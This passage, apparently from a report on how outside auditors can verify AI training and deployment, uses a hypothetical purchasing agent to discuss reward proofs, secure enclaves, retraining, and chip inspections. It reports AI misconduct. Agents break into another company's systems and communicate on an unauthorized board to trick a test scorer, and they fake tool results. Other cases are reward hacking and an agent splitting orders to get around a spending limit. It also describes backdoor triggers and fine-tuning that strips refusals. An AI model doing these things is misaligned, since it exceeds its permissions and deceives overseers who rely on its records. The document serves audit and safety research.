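zkDL, zkLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning were tested on fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, the rewards also need proof, and when another model supplies them, that model's owner may not want to disclose its weights. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this case. The owner of a reward model publishes a commitment to its weights, and each score comes with a proof that the committed model produced it.

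The proof also specifies the request, the numerical settings and the version of the checking software. Without these details, a proof that some model computed some score can easily be attached to the wrong request. When Liao and colleagues tested an ordinary proof of this kind on two small models, it still passed after they swapped the request, the settings, the model commitment or any of three other details. VRMaaS rejected all these swaps.

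They tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Producing a complete proof took 50 to 206 seconds on one GPU, and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds. For the largest model, three quarters of the time went into showing that the computation used the committed weights. Complete timings exist for only four combinations of model size and text length. From these, one can estimate the cost of proving all the scores in the purchasing agent's training, or only a random sample:

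| Reward model and text length | One score | One million scores | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 256 tokens | 49.8 seconds | 1.6 GPU-years | 1.7 GPU-days |
| 1 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | 94.3 seconds | 3.0 GPU-years | 3.3 GPU-days |
| 3 billion weights, 512 tokens | 122.9 seconds | 3.9 GPU-years | 4.3 GPU-days |
| 8 billion weights, 512 tokens | 206.1 seconds | 6.5 GPU-years | 7.2 GPU-days |

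At an assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour, a million proofs for the largest model would cost about 115,000 dollars, and checking them would take one machine around two months. A company could afford that for an important model, but the estimate is probably too low, because an agent's rollouts are often much longer than 512 tokens. Proving only a sample of the scores would cost far less. If the developer commits to all the scores before the sample is drawn, 3,000 valid proofs limit how many scores could be false, just as 3,000 clean rollouts limit how many violations there could be.

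VRMaaS rounds the model's numbers to fit the constraints, so the proved score can differ slightly from the original model's score. When the original and rounded models each picked the better of two answers, they picked the same one in 93.5% to 99% of cases, and agreement was lowest for the longest texts. The rounded model also has to supply the rewards during training, because otherwise the developer would be proving different scores from the ones it used.

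The proof also starts after the software has turned the text into numbers, so it can't establish that no grader saw the agent's chain of thought. The developer could feed the chain of thought to the grader along with the answer. Each proof also reveals to the auditor some values calculated from the secret weights. Each value gives one equation about the weights, and proving a million scores would give a great many. Liao and colleagues note that a different type of commitment could hide these values.

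Most importantly, VRMaaS doesn't show that the reward model is any good, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. Jev's scores for the harmful responses it confidently passed could all have come with valid proofs.

A proof for the whole training loop would have to connect the proofs of its separate steps, showing that the reward model scored the same rollout the agent generated and that the update used that same score. The developer connects two proofs by using the committed output of one as the committed input of the next. Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet implemented a pipeline verifiable from end to end.

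### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. Liu and Sharma's obfuscated program was meant to provide similar protection through software alone. When an enclave starts a program, the chip computes a digest of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. The auditor checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the program both sides agreed on. The developer can then load its secret weights, and only the program's answer leaves the enclave.

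Large models don't fit into most enclaves, and computation inside them is slow. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model entirely inside an enclave, which took 211 seconds instead of 7. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore trains on ordinary GPUs and uses the enclave only for spot checks. They designed it for a customer who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret.

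AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few consecutive updates. During training, the provider saves each block's inputs and outputs and sends the customer digests of them. Later, the customer picks some blocks, and the enclave recomputes them and compares the results with the saved outputs. The output of one block is the input of the next, so a provider who falsifies one block has to falsify its neighbours or leave a mismatch at the boundary.

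Recording made training 18% slower for a model with 8 billion weights and blocks of 4 layers by 16 updates, and 11% slower for one with 14 billion weights. This is far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof adds, but recording also takes 131 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 training examples for the smaller model. At that rate, a million rollouts would take about 64 terabytes.

If the purchasing agent's model has 32 layers, its 2,000 updates make 1,000 such blocks. If one block is false, a random sample of 300 has a 30% chance of including it. The auditor can do better by choosing blocks to match the suspected fraud. Jin and colleagues note that undeclared training data must show up in the blocks that contain the first layers. There are 125 of these, and at the speeds measured for the smaller model, one enclave could check them all in about three and a half hours. A false reward enters the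 calculation at the last layers, so an auditor of the reward cap should check the blocks that contain those.

As with replay, the auditor should choose the blocks only after the provider has sent all the digests. AFTUNE also accepts small numerical differences between the GPU and the enclave. This tolerance makes AFTUNE easier to use with ordinary training software, but it gives the provider the same room to cheat as any replay with a tolerance.

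With an enclave, the auditor has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer's computer. If the maker's keys leak or the maker cooperates with the developer, someone can sign a false attestation for a check that never ran. A design flaw in the chip could also let the developer read or alter the enclave's memory. Jin and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of their analysis. The risk is greatest when the developer owns the machine, because the developer can then open the case and tamper with the hardware for as long as it likes. Running the enclave in a cloud company's data centre offers some protection if the company is independent of the developer. A government that audits a foreign developer may also have to consider which country the chip maker answers to.

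Akgül and colleagues use attestation as an optional supplement to their proofs. The hardware signs "property cards" that identify the training code and its fixed settings, while the zero-knowledge proof covers the arithmetic. The researchers argue that hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data the developer used or whether the updates followed the policy. An auditor who found a flaw in the chip could still rely on the proof of the updates but not on the cards.

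### A computer that both sides trust

The third option is to run the check on ordinary hardware in a locked room, which requires no new cryptography or special chips. The developer and the auditor choose the hardware together, perhaps by picking machines at random from a shop's stock, and inspect it. The room has no network connection, and neither party may enter it alone. The developer loads the training record and the weights, and the auditor loads the checking program. When the program has finished, they take out the result and destroy the storage.

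Such a computer can run any of the checks described so far, including exact replay, at normal speed. The developer's main worry is that the auditor's program might leak the weights through its result. Strictly limiting the size of the result largely solves this. If the program replays 300 updates and reports only "match" or "no match" for each, the result contains at most 300 bits, while 8 billion weights at 16-bit precision take up 128 billion bits. The developer doesn't have to see the auditor's test questions, so the auditor can reuse them. The time each answer takes could also leak information, so the machine should release all answers together at a fixed time.

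The difficulty is in the physical arrangements. Each side has to be confident that the other hasn't hidden a transmitter in the hardware or altered a chip before it reached the shop. The room also needs enough GPUs for the job, which is manageable for 300 updates of the purchasing agent but expensive for a frontier model. The two sides also have to cooperate closely, which may be harder for rival governments than for a company and its auditor.

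### What the auditor still has to establish

The statement that the developer proves is written by a person and can be wrong. If it applies the constraint to the task score before the speed bonus is added, the developer can honestly prove that "the reward" never exceeded 1 while training on rewards of 1.2. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor sees only the constraints, so the constraints have to cover every step from the score to the training update.

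This limits how much code the developer can keep secret. In zkDL, the two sides agree on the network's structure, the training algorithm and the number of updates, and only the data and the weights stay hidden. A developer could also commit to secret code and prove that it ran, but the auditor would then learn only that some unknown program ran correctly. The auditor therefore has to see the part of the code that implements the rule. The auditor should also build the list of allowed actions independently, since a developer who supplies the list could add anything to it. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor recomputes every public table for the same reason.

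A missing constraint is easy to overlook, because honest proofs pass with or without it. The best way to find one is to try to get a false proof accepted. Liao and colleagues tested VRMaaS with 13 attacks and one valid proof, as a control, at each of three combinations of model size and text length. The system rejected every attack and accepted the valid proofs. An auditor could do the same with a false training record, such as one containing a single reward of 1.2.

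Even a proof of the right statement covers only the training run named in its commitments. The purchasing agent's developer could train one agent with the cap, prove that it had done so, and train another without the cap on different machines. If every answer in deployment came with a proof that the first agent had produced it, customers would know that their answers weren't coming from the second agent, but they still wouldn't know that it existed.

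## What happens to a check when the model is retrained or fine-tuned?

Suppose the purchasing agent passes its audit in March, and in April the developer trains it for 50 more updates so it can also order office furniture. The audit covered specific files, which the auditor's report identifies by their digests. The new weights are a different file with a different digest, so findings about the old weights don't automatically apply to them.

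Some findings never depended on the weights. The check in `submit_order` refuses an order above 500 euros whatever the model writes, so this limit survives the 50 updates. The habit of asking a human before unusual purchases exists only in the weights, and the new training may have weakened it. What the auditor has to redo depends on the finding and on what changed:

| Finding | New weights | New harness | New reward code |
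|---|---|---|---|
| The harness refuses orders above 500 euros | Still holds | Read the changed code | Still holds |
| A gate that relies on a judge model blocks most unsafe calls | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests | Still holds |
| No reward in the recorded run was above 1 | True of the old updates only | Still true of the old updates | Read the new code before the next run |
| The policy has a 1.09% risk of going over the limit | Recalculate | Recalculate if the available actions changed | Still holds |
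| The agent asks a human before unusual purchases | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests | Still holds |

New reward code affects the agent only when the developer trains with it, and then the weights change too.

The gate in the second row is ordinary software, but its measured performance depends on the agent it monitors. Ray's statistical guarantee for such gates assumed that future violations would resemble the known ones. After further training, the agent may phrase its orders differently, and the judge may miss more violations.

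Even the first row depends on the agent having no way around the limit. If the agent has a shell and could reach the supplier's password, the limit held in March only because the agent hadn't tried that route. The March result is then a finding about the agent's behaviour, which retraining can change, so the auditor has to test the limit again.

### How fine-tuning affects refusals

Most evidence on learned constraints concerns refusals, because they are easy to measure. Researchers send a model harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and count how many it fulfils. Refusing a harmful request and asking a human are both learned habits, so these experiments provide indirect evidence about the purchasing agent.

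*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. More surprisingly, one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

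Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on only 100 Alpaca examples. They made five passes in batches of 20, for a total of 25 updates, half the purchasing agent's 50. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so a developer who measured only performance could easily have missed the damage.

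A model can pass a safety test perfectly and still fail it after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues gave some models extra safety training on 256 examples, and those models then refused every harmful request in the test. The same 25 fine-tuning updates still raised Llama's rate of harmful responses to 85.7%, higher than without the extra training. With about 10,000 safety examples, the rate still rose to 59.6%.

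An auditor wouldn't have seen the problem by reading the fine-tuning data either. Guo and colleagues used two existing methods to pick the 100 ordinary examples that should interfere least with safety. After fine-tuning on these examples, more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded.

The type and amount of training made a large difference. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, Llama's rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen's rate was 4.5% and 9.1% at the same two sizes. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. So an auditor can't assume that fine-tuning is safe just because it used LoRA.

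Guo and colleagues think that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests, but that the last stage of the computation no longer turns this recognition into a refusal. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state after the final layer with the safe model's state, they restored 97% of the lost tendency to refuse. This is limited evidence for their explanation, because the output follows almost directly from that layer. Better evidence is that a few safety examples restored the refusals. Ten reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. However, this repair produces another set of weights for the auditor to check.

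These experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, in English, and used two random seeds. Larger models may behave differently.

### When the model is an agent

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on harmless examples of browsing the web or writing code. They then gave the resulting agents harmful tasks:

| Model and domain | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
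|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8%, 61.9% | 31.7%, 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0%, 54.0% | 3.2%, 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3%, 57.1% | 3.2%, 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1%, 42.0% | 40.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.2%, 77.8% | 19.9%, 3.2% |

The figures are rough. Another table in the paper gives 76.2% instead of 61.9% for what seems to be the same Llama agent.

GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often on the web after fine-tuning, yet they completed far more harmful tasks, probably because they had become better at using websites. GLM's success rate on harmless web tasks rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A low rate of harmful actions before fine-tuning can therefore mean that the agent declined to act or that it tried and failed. If the purchasing agent placed no risky orders in the March tests because it couldn't operate the supplier's order form, training on furniture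 orders might teach it to use the form. Auditors should record whether the agent declined or failed in each test.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The purchasing agent's 50 updates use reinforcement learning, which may affect existing behavior differently. In *Token Buncher* (2025), reinforcement learning towards harmful goals weakened refusals more than supervised fine-tuning did and preserved more of the model's abilities. That was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how much harm ordinary training on furniture orders would do.

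The auditor can find early signs in the training record that retraining is weakening a check. Suppose a furniture task gives a bonus for speed, and waiting for a human's answer takes time. Attempts in which the agent asks a human will earn less than the rest of their group, so each update will make asking less likely. The auditor can look up the advantages of all the attempts in which the agent asked. If they are mostly negative, the new training worked directly against the habit of asking.

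### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, including claims that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%.

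In their control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention the answers imply as well as from their content.

A standard safety test could miss the change, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, all of these models gave more misaligned answers, including some that had previously seemed unaffected. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore test it with real tool descriptions and order forms, as well as in conversation.

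The change can appear early. In runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Betley and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 10 steps. After about 40 steps, the models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in how likely they were to choose misaligned answers. The purchasing agent's 50 updates are a similar number, although updates can differ greatly in size between runs.

Later experiments found the effect with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues also cite a study in which training on reward hacks caused emergent misalignment, which is especially relevant to reinforcement learning. If the new furniture tasks contain a loophole, such as a reward for any order the agent marks as delivered, learning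 to exploit it might also lead the agent to misbehave on other tasks.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the 20% for GPT-4o came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A single rate also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so the benchmark in that paper measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, along with capability, coherence and refusals, and compares each fine-tuned model with a matched model trained on harmless data. An auditor could do the same by comparing the purchasing agent with a copy trained for 50 updates on ordinary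 office supplies.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Developers want safeguards that survive later training. One idea is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates later fine-tuning during the original training and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning does less damage. Another is to filter the pretraining data, the large body of text a language model first learns from, so that the model never acquires certain dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning then has to teach that knowledge from the beginning rather than simply unlock it.

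In 2023, Qi and colleagues considered both ideas promising, citing evidence from smaller models that suitable pretraining can make harmful fine-tuning harder. They also warned that such measures can't prevent all misuse, because a model may infer harmful content from harmless texts. Filtering suits only some constraints. It might keep a model from learning how to make a weapon, but the purchasing agent must be able to place orders, and its constraint is about when to place them.

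Pruning, which removes selected weights from a finished model, has had mixed results. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a test in which pruned and unpruned models went through the same fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The harmfulness scores afterwards were:

| Model | Not pruned | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
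| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

The benefit was much smaller for the largest model. Three models from two families aren't enough to show that size was the reason, but they do show that the smallest model's result doesn't reliably predict the results for the others.

Other defences act during fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues added 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 22.1% instead of 31.8%, still four times the original rate. Guo and colleagues tested ASAM, a training method that looks for weights where small changes have little effect. After 100 examples, Qwen's rate was 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% without it, but after 5,000 examples it was slightly higher with ASAM (60.3%) than without it (57.9%). *RefusalGuard* is designed to preserve the internal patterns that lead to refusals, and in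 its developers' tests it retained them much better than ordinary LoRA.

There is also a defence against emergent misalignment. The persona study identified a set of directions in the model's internal activations that carries the broad misalignment and exists before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misalignment. The experiment used only one model, which had 14 billion weights.

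Hahm and colleagues put their defence outside the weights by adding a short prefix to each response. The prefix "I can't" made a fine-tuned Llama agent refuse every harmful web task, but cut its success rate on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had another language model suggest prefixes and kept those that preserved performance. These lowered task success by only 1.8% on average, and the agents refused many more harmful tasks. An auditor can confirm from the harness code that the prefix is added, but needs tests to find out whether it still works after the next update.

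These results are all for particular models and amounts of training. LoRA protected Llama's refusals after training on 100 examples but not after 5,000, and the shorter test alone would not have shown that failure. If a developer uses such a defence, the auditor has reason to expect better results from the new tests but still has to run them.

### How to extend a training record

The auditor doesn't have to verify the original 2,000 updates again. The developer can extend the old training record:

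1. The new record begins with the digest of the audited final checkpoint.
2. The developer commits to the new tasks, reward code and settings.
3. The developer trains for 50 updates, records them as before and seals the record.
4. The auditor checks that the starting digest matches the old one, and replays only the new updates.

If the starting digest doesn't match, something happened between the two records that neither of them covers.

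The 50 updates are only 2.5% of the original run, and fewer than the 300 in the original sample, so the auditor can replay all of them. With exact replay, a complete check catches even a single false update, which the original sample had only a 15% chance of catching. At 500 rollouts per update, the extension has 25,000 rollouts, and the auditor can check the origin of every one.

Even a perfect check of the 50 new updates doesn't remove doubts about the original run, where the 300 clean replays left up to 18 false updates plausible. Small extensions also add up. After 40 extensions of 50 updates each, the agent has had as much new training as in the whole original run.

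The new training record has to specify the exact starting point. If the developer continues the old run, the record has to contain the full checkpoint, including the optimiser's state. If the developer keeps only the weights and starts with a fresh optimiser, as is common in fine-tuning, the developer has to record this, because the first updates will differ from those of a continued run.

Donaghy and colleagues show how to record a training run's position in its data. Open-1B's checkpoints store how many documents the run has taken from each source, the state of the random-number generator that picks the next source, and any text left over from the last document. A developer can therefore continue the run on a different cluster, and an auditor can still replay it. This works for a fixed collection of texts, but the purchasing agent's extension also needs the random seeds for its new tasks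 and the policy version that produced each rollout.

### Why behavioural tests start again

The auditor can't shorten behavioural tests in the same way. An update can change every weight, and every weight can affect any answer, so after 2.5% more training, much more than 2.5% of the behaviour may need testing. The auditor also can't pool the March and April results to get a larger sample, because they come from different models.

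If the new agent fails to ask a human before 5% of unusual purchases, 60 tests have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the failure rate is 1%, the auditor needs about 300 tests for the same chance. A developer who fine-tunes the agent every week would need about 15,600 tests a year. This is manageable if a program can check the logs to see whether the agent asked a human, but expensive if a person has to judge each case. The auditor should also keep some tests secret, because later updates might otherwise train the agent to pass them.

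Even a full set of tests can miss behaviour that depends on a trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to fulfil harmful requests only when they contained three particular words. Its harmfulness rate on the ordinary test was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%, but rose to 63.3% when the three words were added. An auditor with a true training record might notice the trigger examples in the data.

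Reading the training data can also miss a problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed every answer that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining answers could still make it misaligned. No reader could have seen the problem in that data, but behavioural tests revealed it. An auditor of a fine-tuned model therefore needs both the record of the new training and a new round of tests.

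### Is the checked model the one in use?

After the April update, the developer has at least two versions of the agent. Both might be running at once, perhaps because some customers haven't moved to the new one. The auditor's findings are useful to customers only if they can tell which version they are using.

A signed manifest helps with this. It is a short file that lists the digests of everything in the deployed agent: the weights, the harness code, the settings, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the exact version of each package. The developer signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The auditor's report can refer to the manifest's digest. If the April manifest differs from the March one only in the weights, the table at the start of this section shows the auditor which checks to repeat.

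Developers often compress a model before deployment by storing each weight with fewer bits. This gives the deployed file a different digest from the last checkpoint in the training record. The manifest should name both files and the program that converted one into the other, so the auditor can repeat the conversion and compare the result with the deployed file. The behavioural tests should use the compressed version, because that is what customers get.

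The signature shows only that the developer claims to run these files, and a server could load different ones. An attestation that covers both the weights and the program would be the strongest remote evidence, though it has the weaknesses of any secure enclave. An auditor with access to the servers could instead compute the digests there, but the developer could switch files after the visit.

Tests of the agent's answers can often expose a completely different model, but they are a poor substitute here because the March and April versions have almost the same weights and give the same answers to most questions. Ong and colleagues' check of internal values also has trouble detecting small changes from further training. A digest would tell the two versions apart, but the auditor has to be sure that it was computed from the file in use.

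If the purchasing agent calls another company's model over the internet, the agent's developer does not have the weights, and the other company can update the model without any change to the developer's code. The developer can record the version name and the dates, but cannot compute a digest of the weights. Any finding about learned behaviour then depends on the provider's promise to keep that version unchanged.

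*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented example to show what happens without good records. A bank fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended an unsuitable product. The bank has to find out which model version, prompt and settings were live on the day of the recommendation, and who had approved them, but the information is scattered across experiment logs, configuration files and emails.

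Ojewale and colleagues propose a log that covers the model's whole life cycle. Each entry has a timestamp and links to the entries it depends on, so an auditor can trace a deployed version back to its evaluation, its fine-tuning run, the version of the training data and the original model. The log also records approvals and exceptions. It treats prompts, tool descriptions and safety rules as versioned files, which matters because a new prompt can change an agent's behaviour without any training. They have published a small software library that adds this logging to common development tools.

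Like a commitment, the log exposes later edits but not entries that were false or missing from the start. An outside auditor would mainly use the log to identify which files to request and compare with their digests.

### Agents that keep learning in use

An agent's behavior can change even if every file in the manifest stays the same. Many agents store notes about past tasks and read them later. These notes become part of the input to the policy, so the same weights can produce different actions in June than in April.

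*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined agents that keep written instructions, called skills, for tasks they have done before. The agents revised their skills using feedback from harmless tasks only. After 100 steps, their performance on harmless tasks had improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but they also carried out more unsafe actions when given harmful requests. This is probably because better instructions help an agent finish harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, and the process that selected the revisions measured only success on harmless tasks.

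The purchasing agent might learn something similar from its work. Suppose the harness refuses an order for 1,200 euros, the agent splits it into three orders of 400 euros, and all three go through. It might then save the note "split large orders into parts below 500 euros". Each order would still be within the single-order limit, but the agent would now get around the limit's purpose on every large purchase. A daily limit on the total would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

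An auditor can treat the stored notes as another versioned file. The harness would log a digest each time the notes change, and the auditor would run the behavioural tests with the notes loaded. If 200 customers each have an agent that keeps its own notes, the agents will soon all differ, and the auditor can test only a sample. The developer could make testing easier by limiting what the agent may store, for example to product codes and delivery times, or by regularly resetting the notes to a tested version.

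Some agents might also update their weights while in use. Each update would produce an untested model, so earlier findings about learned behaviour would stop applying almost immediately. It is more practical to collect the new experience, train a separate copy of the agent on it, and replace the deployed version only after the copy has passed the tests. Between tests, the auditor can rely only on limits that hold for any weights and any notes.

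### Undeclared training runs

Like a proof of training, a true record of one training run doesn't show that no other run took place. The developer could secretly train a copy of the audited checkpoint for 50 updates without the reward cap, then use it internally or sell it elsewhere. Shavit acknowledges that publishing digests of its training records can't prove that a company has no undisclosed models.

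Shavit's system of weight snapshots reveals large undeclared training runs, because their snapshots have no matching training record. Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) takes the snapshots at random times, since a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The firmware stores a digest of each snapshot, and inspectors later read the digests on randomly chosen chips.

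The inspectors also need to know which chips exist. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so Shavit suggests registering each chip when it leaves the factory and updating the register whenever its owner changes. Physical inspections would confirm that the owner still has the chip and hasn't tampered with it.

The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. Suppose a share $q$ of a developer's chips work on an undeclared run for $T$ days, and each chip stores an average of $f$ snapshots per day. A chip in the run has at least one incriminating snapshot with probability $1 - e^{-fT}$. If inspectors examine $s$ chips, the chance of finding at least one such snapshot is about

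$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q\,(1 - e^{-fT})\right)^s.$$

If a developer has 10,000 chips, uses 100 of them for a secret 30-day run, and stores one snapshot per chip every ten days, inspecting 241 chips gives a 90% chance of discovering the run. If the secret run is instead a one-day fine-tuning job on one chip, that chip has only a 9.5% chance of storing a snapshot and inspectors have only a 2.4% chance of picking it, so the chance of discovery is about 0.2%.

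Shavit estimates that smaller training runs take more inspections to catch. If an owner has 100,000 modern chips, inspectors would need about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's, and 771 a year for a run about 30 times as large.

Shavit states that the framework doesn't cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models, which often need only a few consumer GPUs. It also doesn't cover older chips that lack the necessary security features. Some chips would need an exemption because they do other work, such as climate modelling, and inspectors have no simple way to tell this work from training. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights without leaving a trace on the monitored chips.

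A developer could also try to hide a large run by declaring it as several small ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, which inspectors can check. Fine-tuning can't meet this requirement because it starts from a trained model. The rule would need an exception for runs that start from the committed final weights of another declared run. Inspectors could then count the whole chain as one run.

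An auditor could compare a single company's declared runs with its available chip time. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, and its records account for 98% of their working time in a 30-day month. The other 2% is 600 chip-days. That is too little for an undeclared run on 100 chips for the whole month, which would take 3,000 chip-days, but enough for 600 secret fine-tuning jobs of one chip-day each. The developer could also rent chips under another name. Liu and Sharma's rule that developers must register each attempt in advance helps against discarded runs on a monitored machine, but it doesn't reveal training on an unmonitored one.

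No known method gives an outsider much chance of finding a small, undeclared fine-tuning run. An auditor will usually protect the purchasing agent's customers better by checking which weights the servers load and keeping the spending limit in the harness, where secret training can't remove it.

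## What can outside auditors inspect today?

All the checks so far depend on how much access the auditor has. That access can range from an ordinary customer account to on-site work at the developer's offices, and the developer still mostly decides how much to give.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | Checks it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished agent | Behavioural tests, tests for a substituted model | Whether a refusal came from the harness or the model |
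| Weights | Comparing digests, calculating the probability of forbidden actions with a mask removed | How the developer trained the model |
| Code and settings | Reading refusal checks and reward limits, tracing what graders receive | Whether this code ran |
| Training records | Sampling rollouts, recomputing rewards and, with the code, checkpoints and enough GPUs, replay | Training that nobody recorded |
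| Staff | Finding out which records exist and how someone selected them | Whether the answers are true |

The most useful kind of access depends on the constraint being checked. For the purchasing agent's 500-euro limit, the harness code and live settings are more useful to an auditor than the weights. Queries are more useful for checking that the agent asks a human before unusual purchases. Checking the reward cap requires both code and training records.

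Queries alone can also mislead. If the auditor asks the agent to place a 5,000-euro order and none goes through, only the harness logs would show whether the harness blocked the order or the model never tried to place it.

There is little direct evidence on how much deeper access adds. One example is in the *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR monitored models' chains of thought during its own evaluations to find reward hacking. The reasoning showed that the models knew their cheating went against the user's intentions and cheated anyway. An auditor who saw only the answers could have thought the models had misunderstood the user.

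### The METR investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their investigation is the most detailed public case of outsiders reading a frontier developer's agent records.

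The outside auditors received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They also got a copy of a message board the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the auditors' questions. The auditors couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

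OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the investigation went on. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't tell from the sample how many agents had stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out such gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, which covered nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. With the additional data, the investigators substantially revised their report. For example, they learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent.

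They also found a good way to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor of the purchasing agent could do the same with 100 orders from the suppliers' books, looking for each one in the agent's logs.

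Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. The test contributed because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

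### When the agent falsifies the record

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that the agents had deliberately faked. The transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The automatic search missed some fakes, so the true share is probably higher, and the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

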